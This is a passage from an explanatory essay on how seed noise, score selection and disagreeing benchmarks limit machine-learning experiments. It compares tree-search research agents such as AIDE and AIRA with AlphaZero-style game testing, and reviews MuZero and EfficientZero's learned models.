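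*D* = (1.96 + 0.84) × *s* × √(2/*n*)

and, solving for *n*,

*n* = 2 × 2.8² × (*s*/*D*)² ≈ 16 × (*s*/*D*)²

for each recipe. What matters is the size of the improvement relative to the noise, and it matters as a square. Halving the improvement quadruples the bill. At 45 GPU-hours a run, counting both recipes:

| Improvement *D* | Runs per recipe | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2*s* | 4 | 360 |
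| *s* | 16 | 1,440 |
| *s*/2 | 63 | 5,670 |
| *s*/4 | 252 | 22,680 |

(The formula takes *s* as known. When the team has to estimate *s* from the same few runs, it needs a little more than the top row shows.)

The gradual learning-rate schedule described at the start lowered the loss by 0.02, and changing the seed moved it by about 0.01. If 0.01 is the standard deviation, the improvement is twice the seed noise, so the first row of the table applies, and confirming it takes four runs of each recipe and costs about $5,000. Confirming that one change to one small model gives an improvement of half the seed noise would cost about $80,000.

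Teams face the lower rows less often than the formula might suggest, at least on recipes with room for improvement. Lin and colleagues, who report results in units of seed noise (*s*), gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the records of 300 past experiments and asked it for changes to ordinary language-model recipes. Forty percent of its proposals gained more than 2*s*, a difference that shows up in a handful of runs. But on NanoChat, a heavily tuned recipe, none of the methods they compared had an average gain much above 2*s*, even when credited with the best of four attempts. As a recipe gets better, the remaining improvements tend to shrink while the seed noise stays the same, so each further improvement takes more runs to confirm.

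One way to make a comparison less noisy is to give both recipes the same seeds, in the hope that the luck of the data order affects both equally and cancels out of the difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) did this with models of 3 billion weights. Over three seeds, the ordinary recipe's average benchmark score ranged over 0.5 points, but the gain from the new recipe ranged over only 0.2. That is encouraging, but three seeds are too few to rely on. Sharing seeds may also help less than this result suggests, because tiny disturbances were found to produce most of the spread, and any difference between two recipes will soon make their training runs diverge even with the same seed.

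A smoother measure can greatly reduce the number of runs an experiment needs. Heineman and colleagues compared benchmarks by a signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the best and worst of 25 models divided by the typical movement between late checkpoints, with both scaled by the average score. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the ratio was 2.0 when they counted the programs that passed and 41.8 when they measured the probability the model gave to the reference solution. If seed noise shrinks in the same proportion, the number of runs needed falls by a factor of more than 400. However, the smoother measure doesn't track exactly what a user wants, which is a program that works. A model can write a working program that looks nothing like the reference solution.

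### The best score of many

Teams usually try dozens of recipes and keep the one with the highest score. This selection adds its own error, because the top-scoring run is likely to have been lucky as well as good.

In the extreme case, a team tests 60 changes once each and none of them has any effect, so the measured gains are pure noise. The largest of 60 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change will appear to gain about 2.3*s*. With *s* = 0.01 that is 0.023, slightly more than the real improvement from the gradual schedule, so a team that looked only at its best result would report it as a real improvement.

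Usually some of the changes help. Suppose the true gains of all 60 changes follow a bell curve centered on zero, with the same standard deviation *s* as the noise. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √2 × *s*, and the largest is about 3.3*s*. On average, half of any measured gain is real, so the winner's true gain is about 1.6*s*.

Choosing the top scorer was still sensible. With perfect measurements the team would have found a change worth 2.3*s*, so noise reduced its gain by about 30%. But the team shouldn't trust the winner's original score. It should run the winner again with new seeds and report only the new scores, since luck in the first run doesn't affect the second. Rerunning the top five four times each would add 20 runs to the original 60.

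The same arithmetic limits how accurate any judge of experiments can appear. In this example, even if a judge knew the true gain of every change, their predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured gains, because the rest of the variation is chance. One researcher interviewed by Forethought said that noise in the data also limits how good anyone can become at choosing experiments, and thought that many people were already good at it. The other interviewees were split. Estimates of the speed-up from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to fivefold, which suggests that nobody had measured this limit.

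### The same problem in games

People who build game programs have the same difficulty when they test whether a new version is stronger, and they solve it by playing many games.

AlphaGo Zero's rule that a new network had to win 55% of its games against the old one was a test of this kind. If two equally strong networks play 100 games, a given one will win at least 55 of them nearly one time in five. Over 400 games, it will reach 55% about one time in forty. Each game compares both players at once, so the sample-size formula halves to *n* ≈ 8 × (*s*/*D*)². If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, *s* is 0.5 for a single game between nearly equal players. Detecting a true winning rate of 55% instead of 50% means *D* is 0.05, so the test takes about 800 games. One chip could play them in six or seven hours at the rate AlphaZero generated Go games.

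The developers of Stockfish look for much smaller gains. On Fishtest, a public testing network that runs on volunteers' computers, a version of the program with a proposed change plays the current version until the result is clear, often over tens of thousands of games. Detecting an edge of half a percentage point would take about 80,000 games by the formula, and somewhat fewer in practice, because draws make chess results less variable than coin tosses. At AlphaZero's rate of play, 80,000 games would take about 80 chip-hours.

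A single game is far noisier than a single training run, relative to the improvement being tested. In the Stockfish example, the improvement is a hundredth of the noise in one game. In the most compute-intensive row of the table for training recipes, it was a quarter of the noise in one run. Game programmers can still detect the smaller effect because each repeat takes only a few seconds of a chip's time. A language-model team needs 22,680 GPU-hours to detect the larger one, and may not try. Noise would be a minor problem in machine-learning experiments if they took little compute to repeat.

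### When the scores disagree

Repeating a machine-learning experiment reduces noise, but it doesn't help when two precise measurements support opposite conclusions. Such conflicts can arise because a trained model can be scored in many ways. In chess, the rules determine who won, so no other score can contradict the result.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale* tests a recipe that trains a model on artificial strings of matching brackets before any ordinary text. This might teach the model something about the nested structure of sentences. With 3 billion weights, the recipe raised the average benchmark score by 1.7 to 1.9 points in all three seeds, far outside the noise. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, while the ordinary recipe's own score varied by 1.6 points. So the recipe helps, but there is no good evidence that it helps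 with grammar. A team that ran only the grammar test might have rejected it.

An average over benchmarks hides disagreements between them. If a change gains 2 points on a test of knowledge and loses 1 on a test of programming, the plain average rises by half a point. If programming counts three times as much, the average falls by a quarter of a point. The right weights depend on what the model is for, so the experiment can't determine them. Adding more benchmarks also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a change that does nothing has a 64% chance of appearing to affect at least one of them.

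Some of the disagreement comes from bad tests. MMLU, an exam covering dozens of subjects, has 20 in which at least 5% of the questions contain errors. Heineman and colleagues found that half of these were also among the 20 subjects with the worst signal-to-noise ratios. They got a better ratio from 16 well-chosen subjects than from the whole exam.

Validation loss avoids much of this because it is a single smooth number, and most experiments in this field use it. A model that predicts text better is usually better at other things too. But the loss doesn't show how much computation an improvement took. Lin and colleagues give ordinary language models a fixed number of training tokens, and give diffusion models (which fill in hidden words over several passes) a fixed amount of computation. When the number of tokens is fixed, a change that slows the processing of every token can still lower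 the loss, even if it is a poor use of chips. When computation is fixed, a slower model trains on fewer tokens, so the change has to help enough to make up for them. The same change can therefore pass one test and fail the other, even when both measurements are correct.

In their experiments on serving software, Wang and colleagues use tokens per second as the score, provided that the quality of the answers stays acceptable. This combines speed and quality into one number that a program can rank. But somebody had to decide beforehand how much quality is enough, and a different decision could produce a different winner.

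Safety is harder to score. Validation loss measures how well a model predicts its test text, but not whether the model will help someone with a dangerous request. A team has to test that separately, and the results can conflict because a model that refuses more requests may be safer but less useful. Lin and colleagues warn that the gains they measure do not guarantee that a change is safe or even broadly useful.

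Finally, an experiment can give a clear result but answer the wrong question. The researchers Forethought interviewed counted this as a kind of bug, in which someone misunderstands the problem, runs an experiment, and sees only from the results that it was misguided. A chess program can lose a game through a bad move, but it can't make this kind of mistake because the rules define its goal. When asked how much faster experimental work would go without bugs of any kind, the researchers gave answers from 5% to five times.

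## Tree search over experiments with real training runs

Several research groups have built programs that search over machine-learning experiments in much the way AlphaZero searches over moves. Each node of the tree is a program that trains a model, and the search scores it by running it. Most of these groups test on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. The models are usually much smaller than language models, but each competition has fixed data, a single score and a leaderboard of human results.

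### How AIDE works

Many of these systems build on AIDE (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025). Each node in its tree is a complete Python script that trains a model and prints a score on validation data. A language model writes the scripts, using one of three *operators*. Draft writes a script from scratch. Debug uses the error messages from a crashed script to repair it without changing the approach. Improve makes exactly one change to a working script, such as switching the optimiser, so that the effect of that change on the score is visible.

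AIDE picks the operator by a simple fixed rule. It drafts until it has a set number of starting scripts. It then debugs any crashed script that still has repair attempts left, and otherwise improves the working script with the best score. AIDE also gives the language model a summary of earlier attempts and their results. When time runs out, it submits the script with the best validation score.

One of the competitions that Jiang and colleagues used asks for predictions of hourly bicycle rentals. The score is an error, so lower is better. With invented scores, a run might go like this:

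1. Draft a script that uses decision trees. It scores 0.42.
2. Draft one that uses a neural network. It crashes.
3. Draft one that uses a linear formula. It scores 0.60.
4. Debug the neural network. It scores 0.47.
5. Improve the decision trees by marking rush hours. The score falls to 0.39.
6. Improve that script by changing its learning rate. The score is 0.40, so the next attempt starts again from the script that scored 0.39.

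The neural network may never get another turn, even if two more changes would have brought it down to 0.35.

Every node requires one execution, as Ko, Wang and colleagues point out in *MLE-World* (2026), so the trees stay small. In *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), a complete AIDE run has 30 nodes. In *AIRA2* (2026), Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues estimate that an agent running one experiment at a time evaluates only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on competitions that need heavy computation.

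### AIDE beside AlphaZero

| | AlphaZero | AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Node | a position | a script |
| Step to a new node | a legal move | draft, debug or improve |
| Source of suggestions | the network's priors | a language model |
| Choice of where to search | average value, prior and visit count | the best score so far |
| Evaluation of a node | a value network, in about 0.05 milliseconds | running the script, for up to several hours |
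| Nodes per search | 800 simulations for one move | tens or hundreds for a whole task |
| Final choice | the most visited move | the best validation score |
| Effect on later searches | trains the network | none |

AIDE's search resembles AlphaZero's in two ways. Its language model narrows the search, much as AlphaZero's priors do, by generating a few plausible changes to a script out of the endless possible ones. AIDE can also return to any earlier script and branch from it, because a script is only text.

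However, AIDE has no value network. A validation score measures how good a script is now, while AlphaZero's value estimates how the game will end. In the bicycle example, AIDE needs an estimate of how low the error could go if it kept working on the neural network, and 0.47 is a poor guide to that. AlphaZero can check a doubtful move by looking further ahead with almost no extra compute, whereas AIDE would have to run more scripts.

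AlphaZero also reduces errors by averaging many evaluations, while AIDE takes the single best score and therefore favours scripts that were lucky. A run doesn't change the weights of AIDE's language model, so the model's judgement doesn't improve from one competition to the next.

Even so, AIDE greatly improved the results of the models of its time. On the easier competitions in MLE-bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 Kaggle tasks, the language model o1-preview won a medal 7.6% of the time by itself and 36.4% of the time with AIDE. A medal means scoring as well as the human competitors who won one. Part of the gain came from a rise in valid submissions, from 64% to 92%. The results are therefore evidence that repeated attempts and debugging help, but they don't show whether the tree matters.

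### Greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search

A search is *greedy* if it always works on the best candidate so far, as AIDE does. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a less greedy rule would do better. They separated the search rule from the operators so they could vary one without changing the other. Their agents, called AIRA, worked on the 22 easier MLE-bench tasks with one H200 chip and 24 hours per attempt. Each agent made 20 attempts at every task with the language model DeepSeek-R1, or 10 with OpenAI's o3.

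The Monte Carlo version follows the same loop as AlphaZero's search, but a real run takes the place of the value network. From a parent program *u*, it picks the child *v* with the highest

score(*v*) = *Q*(*v*) + *c* × √(log *N*(*u*) / *N*(*v*))

where *Q* and *N* are again the average value and the visit count, with validation scores rescaled so that the worst result so far is 0 and the best is 1. The main experiments set *c* to 0.25. If the parent has 20 visits, a child with one visit gets a bonus of 0.43 and a child with ten gets 0.14. The search therefore prefers the less explored program unless its average is more than 0.29 lower. There is no prior in the formula.

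The evolutionary version keeps a fixed number of programs. It chooses parents with probability proportional to their scores, then either improves one parent or combines two. The new programs replace the weakest.

With AIDE's own operators, neither alternative beat the greedy rule, and varying *c* from 0 to 0.75 changed little. Toledo and colleagues concluded that AIDE's operators produced too little variety for a search to explore. They wrote new operators that prompted the language model for simple ideas first and more complex ones later, and showed it only the attempts that branched from the same program. With these operators, the medal rate of greedy search rose from 39.8% to 45.5%, and switching to Monte Carlo search raised it to about 47%.

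That last step of 1.5 points is too small to show which rule is better. An agent's 440 attempts give its medal rate a standard error of up to 2.4 points, though less if the differences between tasks are set aside. MLE-bench's developers reported a medal rate of 35.2% for AIDE with o1-preview. Moving it into the new test environment raised that rate to 45.9%, so the surrounding software mattered far more than the search rule. Testing one agent with one language model can take up to 10,560 GPU-hours, because each of the 440 attempts can run for 24 hours.

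Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, compared six agents that used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and the same software for editing and running code. Each agent had 100 executions on each of 18 research tasks, and repeated every task three times. The AI Scientist v2, which uses a four-stage tree search, came first with an average improvement of 0.193, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible scores. The simplest agent, autoresearch, which keeps a change only if the validation score improves, reached 0.192. AIRA's Monte Carlo search came last.

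This doesn't rule out Monte Carlo search for experiments. Toledo and colleagues found that rankings can change a lot when there are few repeats, and recommended at least 10 per task. Zou and colleagues had three. Another Monte Carlo agent, *MARS* (2026), beat both AIDE and the AIRA agents under identical constraints. It adds planning around the compute budget and a memory of lessons from different branches. But a tree of 100 programs is small for Monte Carlo search. In AIRA, each expansion creates five new programs, so 100 executions allow only 20 expansions, and filling the first three levels of the tree would take 155 programs.

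Zou and colleagues suggest that the better rule depends on the task. Greedy search quickly accumulates improvements when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when most changes fail, and a search with several active branches then has a better chance. They built an agent that starts greedily and branches out once progress stops, and it beat the other six. Eric Jang described a similar weakness on the Dwarkesh Podcast after automating many of the experiments for the rebuilt Go program. He said the Claude models of early 2026 were good at tuning settings and running experiments but poor at choosing the next experiment, and that they seldom identified a whole line of work as a dead end.

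### The gap between validation and test scores

An agent has only validation scores to guide its search, but its final medal depends on separate test data. Toledo and colleagues found that over AIDE's 24 hours, validation scores kept improving while test scores levelled off and then fell slightly. Longer runs made this worse. Over 90 hours, the AIRA greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then declined, and the Monte Carlo agent's began to decline after about 50 hours.

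To measure the effect of the gap between validation and test scores, the researchers let the agents use test scores, which a real competitor could not see. Using them for both the search and the final choice raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for AIRA's greedy search and 16.6 for AIDE. When the agents searched with validation scores and used test scores only to choose the final program, they still gained 9 to 11.6 points. This was all or nearly all of the benefit for the Monte Carlo and evolutionary agents, which means that their searches had found good programs but they lost medals by submitting the wrong ones.

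These figures probably overstate what a better method of choosing could achieve, because picking the highest test score also picks programs that did well on the test data by chance. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best result was more practical and gained about 10 points, but it works only where the rules allow three submissions.

Toledo and colleagues attributed the decline to overfitting, meaning that the search had adapted to quirks of its validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later tested another explanation. In the earlier setup, each script split the data and calculated its own score, so scores from different scripts might not be comparable. A script could get the highest score because of a favourable split or a bug. In one case, a bug produced perfect validation scores and ruined the rest of the search.

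In their new system, AIRA2, the agents never score themselves. A separate program divides the labelled data once: 80% for training, 10% to guide the search and 10% to choose the final program. The agents see only the resulting score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran this on 30 competitions, with three repeats, and measured the percentage of human competitors that the agent beat:

| | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
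|---|---|---|
| Scripts score themselves | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden evaluation | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed evaluation, the decline disappeared. If the agents had been adapting to the data that guided the search, choosing the final program on unseen data should have helped a lot, but it made little difference. Noise in the scores is therefore the more likely cause. This matters for the comparison with games because a research team can provide a fixed test, which makes the score more consistent without reducing the time or compute each experiment needs. The chosen programs still scored about 4 points below the best ones the search had found.

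The same system shows what a search gains from using its earlier results. It ran eight agents at once, each with its own chip, and let them build on a shared collection of programs. When the eight agents instead started afresh each time, they reached only 65.2 after 72 hours. A single agent that did build on its earlier results reached 63.5, so the seven extra chips had added speed but almost nothing else.

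### Learning from executed ideas

None of these searches trains the language model on what it finds. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) first searched with fixed models and then trained a model on the results. They built a system that turns a written research idea into code, runs it and returns the score. They used it on two problems. The first was to improve the training of a 124-million-weight language model within 25 minutes, and the second was to improve a reinforcement-learning recipe that teaches mathematics to a 1.5-billion-weight model.

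The search was evolutionary. In each of ten rounds, a language model wrote 80 ideas for the first problem or 50 for the second. Some combined earlier successes, and the rest had to differ from earlier ideas. The share that had to be new started at half and shrank over time.

On the mathematics problem, the best recipe raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. The improvement over the starting recipe is far too large to be luck, but the 0.6-point lead over the student could be, since 69.4% is the best of 500 ideas on the same validation data that guided the search. On the language-model problem, the best recipe reached a target loss in 19.7 minutes, down from 35.9. Human experts had reached it in 2.1 minutes by December 2025. Of the three language models tested, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the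 rounds went on.

Si and colleagues then used the scores as rewards to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas. For the language-model problem, each update needed 128 simultaneous experiments on eight GPUs each, or 1,024 GPUs in total. The 68 updates produced about 8,700 outcomes and took up to 29,000 GPU-hours. Lin and colleagues had only estimated the resources needed for this kind of programme, which Si and colleagues ran with about a third as many outcomes.

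The average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each batch showed no upward trend. The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the code failed. The starting recipe had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that ran and matched it earned about 0.31. If the share of such ideas rose from 63% to 80% and the rest failed, the average would rise by the same amount. Much of what the model learned may therefore have been how to propose ideas whose code runs.

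The number of ideas in a batch of 128 that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 at the start to 119 by the end. These changes were swapping one standard normalisation layer for another and averaging the weights from different points in training. The model also came to reason more briefly before answering, apparently because longer reasoning led to complicated ideas that failed more often.

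AlphaZero's training avoids this problem in two ways. Its search supplies an improved target for every position, whereas here each idea got one number. Its developers also want a higher average, because a more reliable player wins more games. A research team, by contrast, cares most about the best idea in a batch, because it can discard 127 bad ideas and keep one good one. The result does not show that training on real outcomes must fail, because Si and colleagues used a standard training method that doesn't reward variety, on a much weaker model than the ones that did well in the search. However, their early attempts to add a reward for variety showed no clear gain.

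### Tasks with quick and reliable scores

Search over programs does better when each program can be tested in seconds or minutes. One such task is writing a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. A computer can check that the kernel gives the right answer, then time it repeatedly to average out small variations.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave AIDE seven research tasks that human experts had also attempted. On average, AIDE was ahead for the first six hours, but the experts later overtook it. On the kernel task, its final program beat those of all nine experts, even though they had up to 64 hours. It did worse on tasks where progress required several coordinated steps, and on one of these it kept making small repairs to the same approach.

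Kernel writing shares most of the properties that make games easy to learn from. Tests are quick and take little compute, so results are plentiful, and the fastest correct kernel wins. The result is also nearly exact because the test measures what the team wants, at least on that chip and with inputs of that size. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, works on problems of this kind. It keeps several separate populations of programs and uses a language model to modify them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues credit fast, checkable feedback for the success of such agents in mathematics and software.

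Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, applies the idea to training runs that last only minutes. As with a game simulator, each trial takes little compute and finishes quickly, so the search can collect many outcomes. A single validation score shows which run did better, though it may leave out other things that matter. The results are still not exact, because the score varies with the seed and a change that helps a short run may not help a long one.

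Seed noise is a particular problem for a rule that keeps every apparent improvement. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect at all and never measures its current best recipe again. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the starting score, the second has a 1 in 3 chance of setting a new record, and so on:

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The agent would keep about four useless changes and record each as an improvement. Short runs at least make it practical to repeat the apparent winners. But repeating a short run can't show whether a recipe also helps larger models, and Si and colleagues did not test this for their best recipes.

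## What MuZero's learned model replaces and what it still needs

AlphaZero computes the result of a move by applying the rules of the game, and AIDE measures the effect of a change to a script by running the script. A program can also predict the consequences of an action with a learned model, a network trained on past experience. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) cites scientific modelling as a field where simulators are expensive, and StarCraft II as a game whose simulator is cumbersome to run.

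The best-known program of this kind is DeepMind's MuZero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without using the rules to look ahead. It also learned 57 Atari 2600 video games from screen images.

### Three functions in place of the rules

MuZero's network consists of three functions. The *representation function*, *h*, turns what the player has observed into a block of numbers called the hidden state. In Go the observation is the last 8 board positions. In chess it is the last 100, because some draws depend on what happened many moves ago. The *dynamics function*, *g*, takes a hidden state and an action, and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The *prediction function*, *f*, does the work of AlphaZero's network, giving priors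 *p* and a value *v*:

*s*₀ = *h*(observations)

*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ = *f*(*s*ₖ)

For the chess player who can capture a rook or make a quiet knight move, AlphaZero would work out the position after the knight move from the rules and pass it to its network. MuZero encodes the current board once with *h*, applies *g* to the hidden state and the knight move, and gets a value from *f*. To consider Black's rook retreat, it applies *g* again to the resulting hidden state and the retreat. Below the starting position, the tree contains hidden states instead of boards. The search is otherwise almost the same as AlphaZero's and takes a similar amount of computation.

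The learned model also doesn't check whether moves are legal or whether the game has ended. MuZero checks legality only at the current position, where it can query the real game. Deeper in the tree, the search can consider illegal moves, but the network soon learns to give them very low priors because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate with imaginary moves, and training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result.

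### Training over five steps

To train the network, MuZero picks a position from a stored game and encodes it with *h*. It then feeds *g* the next five actions from that game, one after another. This is called unrolling the model for *K* = 5 steps. At the starting position and after each step, it compares the network's outputs with what the stored game contains:

loss = Σ [ *ℓ*ʳ(*u*, *r*) + *ℓ*ᵛ(*z*, *v*) + *ℓ*ᵖ(*π*, *p*) ] + *c*‖*θ*‖²

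The sum runs from *k* = 0 to *K*. The first term measures how far the predicted reward *r* is from the real reward *u*. As in AlphaZero's loss, the other three terms compare the value *v* with its target *z*, compare the priors *p* with the visit shares *π*, and keep the weights small.

Board games give no reward before the end, so for them MuZero drops the reward term and uses the final result as the value target *z*. Atari games can last half an hour and award points along the way, so their value target is the sum of the next 10 rewards and the search's estimate of everything after them, discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step.

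Suppose the stored game continued with the knight move, the rook retreat and three more moves, and White won. The network receives the board only at the start. To predict a White win after the fifth move, it has to carry forward whatever in those five moves affected the result. If it fails, training adjusts *g* as well as *h* and *f*, because the error passes back through all three.

### Value equivalence

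The loss does not require the hidden state to resemble the real position, or even to contain enough information to reconstruct it. Under the principle Schrittwieser and colleagues call *value equivalence*, a sequence of actions starting from the same real state should earn the same total reward in the model as in the real game. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the model has to represent the ball's path but can leave out the colour of the border. Earlier models that predicted every pixel of the next screen used much of their capacity on such details.

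*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) formally defines value equivalence relative to a set of policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A model is value equivalent for the set if it assigns every policy in it the correct value. If the set includes every deterministic policy, planning with the model can find the best one. But MuZero trains only on games played with policies it has followed, so minimizing its loss does not ensure that the model assigns other policies the correct value.

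### Looking ahead still takes real games

MuZero's learned model replaces the simulator only during search, when it predicts where possible moves lead. MuZero still needs the simulator to play the real games it learns from and to determine who won under the rules. For each board game, it used 1,000 TPUs to play these games against itself and 16 to train on them.

The Atari version of MuZero used 20 billion frames of real play per game, or more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The learned model replaced the simulator in planning, but MuZero still had plenty of real outcomes to train on.

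Schrittwieser and colleagues also built MuZero Reanalyze, which used 200 million frames, a hundredth as many as ordinary MuZero. It searches stored positions again with its latest network, much as Eric Jang's rebuilt Go program did. The new search often gives better visit shares than the original, and Reanalyze uses these as the policy target in 80% of its updates. It also uses each stored state about twice on average, while ordinary MuZero uses only one state in ten. The real rewards in the old games don't change, but the program can learn more from them as its network improves. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues applied the same method to learning from a fixed dataset, with no new play.

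Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score. MuZero's median over the 57 games was 2,041%. Reanalyze's was much lower, at 731%, but still above the 431% of the best earlier agent with 200 million frames.

### How far ahead the model can be trusted

In Go, MuZero trained with searches of 800 simulations, which took about 0.1 seconds each. Schrittwieser and colleagues then gave the trained program up to 10 seconds a move, and it improved as much with the extra time as AlphaZero, which had the exact rules. The longer searches reached well beyond the five steps used in training, so this is strong evidence that a learned model can be good enough for deep planning.

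Larger searches helped less in Atari. Scores rose slightly as the search grew to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and dipped a little. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate than the Go model. The policy may also have already learned most of what search could add, since MuZero played well even when it took its moves straight from the policy.

Search contributed more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers removed the search and replaced MuZero's training objective with a standard one that learns the values of actions directly. With the same network size and amount of training, this version learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

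He and colleagues tested the model more directly in three small deterministic tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. They compared the reward that a sequence of actions earned with the reward that the model predicted. For the agent's own policy, the error was near zero over a step or two and grew with each further step. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In the first two tasks, models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agent learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, because the search may miss a much better policy if the model predicts its reward wrongly.

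The same researchers then ran tree searches with the learned model and with the true simulator, removing the value network so that only the model's quality would matter. In one set of searches they also replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, so nothing steered the search towards familiar moves. With the true simulator, this search could still find good actions. With the learned model, it worked to some extent in the pole task and failed completely in the other two. Restoring the prior helped, and He and colleagues found that this was partly because it kept the search on actions where the model was more accurate. Even then, planning with the learned model improved on the prior by much less than planning with the true simulator did, and in Breakout it gave no improvement.

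These tests used the model on its own, without the value network that MuZero normally has. They still show that the prior, which saves computation in AlphaZero because the simulator is exact for every legal move, also reduces the effect of the model's errors on the search in MuZero.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's hidden states by training a second network to turn them back into pictures. They tested two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and three Atari games. In the board games, the pictures stayed clear for several steps but had blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout were often blurred or missing. The hidden states therefore drift away from the real game, and they drift faster when the screen is more complicated.

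MuZero often still played well despite this drift. In Go and Gomoku, some predicted values were too high and others too low, so the averages that the search uses were more accurate than single values. In one Gomoku search, the model continued past Black's win and White completed a row of five, but the predicted value still favoured Black. But averaging can't remove an error that all the values share. If each of 100 values has an independent error of 0.2, their average has an error of about 0.02, but if they are all 0.2 too high, so is the average.

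Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, which the agent had already mastered. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues used much smaller networks than DeepMind's, so the decline may start at a different point in DeepMind's agents. Even so, more search can make play worse with a learned model, whereas with an exact simulator it at worst wastes computation in these games.

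### Learning from two hours of play

Researchers have since reduced the need for real play much further. Their usual test, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. The agent acts once every four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The human testers also had two hours to practise.

EfficientZero, which Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, was the first agent to beat the human average under this limit. Plain MuZero did badly with so little data. Rewards, values and visit shares gave it too little information to learn an accurate model, so Ye and colleagues made three changes:

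- After each predicted step, training compares the hidden state from *g* with the one that *h* produces from the real next screen. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match instead of a single reward.
- The network predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball, but hard to say in exactly which frame the point will be lost.
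- For older games, the value target uses fewer of the recorded rewards and hands over sooner to a fresh search, because the current agent would no longer play as it did then.

EfficientZero's mean score was 194% of the human level. Removing the first change lowered it to 88%, and removing either of the others lowered it to just under 150%. The first change departs from pure value equivalence because it makes the model follow the real screen, including details that don't affect the reward. Predicting only what matters for planning worked well with billions of frames, but with little data the agent needed to learn from everything it observed.

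*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improved the search and the value targets. The table combines its Atari 100k results with the earlier figures for MuZero. The first two rows cover 57 games and the others 26, so only rows with the same amount of play are directly comparable.

| Agent | Real play per game | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | over 10 years | 2,041% |
| MuZero Reanalyze | 39 days | 731% |
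| MuZero, limited data | 2 hours | 23% |
| EfficientZero | 2 hours | 109% |
| BBF | 2 hours | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2 hours | 129% |

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a *model-free* agent, which means it estimates the value of each action directly and never searches ahead. Its mean score, 225%, is close to EfficientZero V2's 243%. Much of the reduction in data must therefore come from sources other than planning, such as larger networks and more training on each stored frame. BBF does learn to predict its own future hidden states, but only as an extra training task that improves its network.

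*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports 110% of the human score with one model shared across all the games, whereas EfficientZero trains a separate model for each. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of BBF and raised its score from 84% to 96%, on an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The combined agent needed about eight times as much GPU time for the same two hours of play. The extra GPU time would not be worthwhile in Atari, where more play takes very little compute, but it could be where each real outcome is expensive.

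Some agents use the learned model for practice as well as look-ahead. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) describes agents that use real play only to train the model, then do all their trial and error in games that the model generates. However, the model's predictions are derived from the real games, so practising on them can't correct the model's errors.

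### What the agents still rely on

Most of these games award points often. When points are rare, an agent may never earn one and so have nothing to learn from. MuZero scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge even with 20 billion frames, because the player must complete a long series of steps before earning any points. The human tester scored 4,753. Atari 100k mostly avoids this problem because, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note, its 26 games do not require advanced exploration or memory. One exception is Private Eye, where EfficientZero V2 scored about 100 points and the human tester scored 69,571.

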